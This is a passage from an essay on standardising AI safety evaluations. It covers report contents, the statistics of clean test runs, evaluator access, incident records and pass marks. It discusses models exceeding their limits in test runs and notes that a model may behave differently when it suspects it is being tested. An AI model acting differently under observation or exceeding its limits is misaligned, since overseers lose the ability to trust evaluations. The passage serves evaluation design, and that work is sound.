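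The two positions are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The fear that standards might lock in bad methods applies to tests of how a model behaves. Many of the complaints about uneven assessments concern what evaluators may see and what they must disclose, which changes more slowly than test methods do. Brundage and colleagues hold roughly this view. They want a standard process and report structure, but would let auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected.

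### What could be standardised now

Reporting looks the most ready to standardize, because it doesn't depend on having found the best test. A result such as "nine of 43 runs" means little unless the reader also knows the model version, whether the safeguards were on and what the model could access. A standard could require evaluators to disclose these facts, along with who paid them, what the company refused to show them and whether the company could change the report.

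Two evaluators could both report that they "found no problems" on very different evidence, because the strength of a clean result depends on the number of runs. Suppose Mythos 5 had stayed within its limits in all 43 runs. If the runs were independent and alike, the true rate of misconduct could still have been as high as about 7%, because a model with that rate would produce 43 clean runs about 4% of the time (0.93⁴³ ≈ 0.04). To be similarly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs.

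Standard terms for evaluators' access could follow soon. A committee could draft minimum terms from the EU code, the METR agreement and the lower assurance levels, covering how long evaluators get, which versions they can test, whether employees may speak freely and who decides when the work ends. Companies could fairly object to some requests, since a leaked model or training method could be dangerous as well as costly. That is a reason to specify security measures in the terms and to delay the fullest access until people have tested ways to secure it. Access also does not guarantee useful results, which is the concern of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

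Incident records are also suitable for standardisation. The EU code already sets deadlines for first reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A common format would let investigators compare cases from different companies, as they do with aircraft accidents. The records should include near misses. The AISI incident harmed nobody, so a system that recorded only harmful incidents could have left it out, even though it led both AISI and Anthropic to change how they test.

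Tests of whether a model will misbehave are much further from being ready. Unlike a chimney's emissions, a model's behaviour may change if it concludes that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that invalid reasoning about simulations makes simulated misconduct harder to interpret, but running the same test on real people would be reckless. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning shows it thought the situation was simulated. A reporting standard could adopt that rule now. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to use as evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

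Pass marks are the least ready, because a retailer, a hospital and a national security agency might each accept a different rate of misconduct from the same model, and no committee has the authority to choose for all of them. Even if they agreed on a limit of one in 1,000, evaluators would still have to agree on which situations to count. A model could easily meet that limit on routine office work but far exceed it on the kind of task that AISI set.
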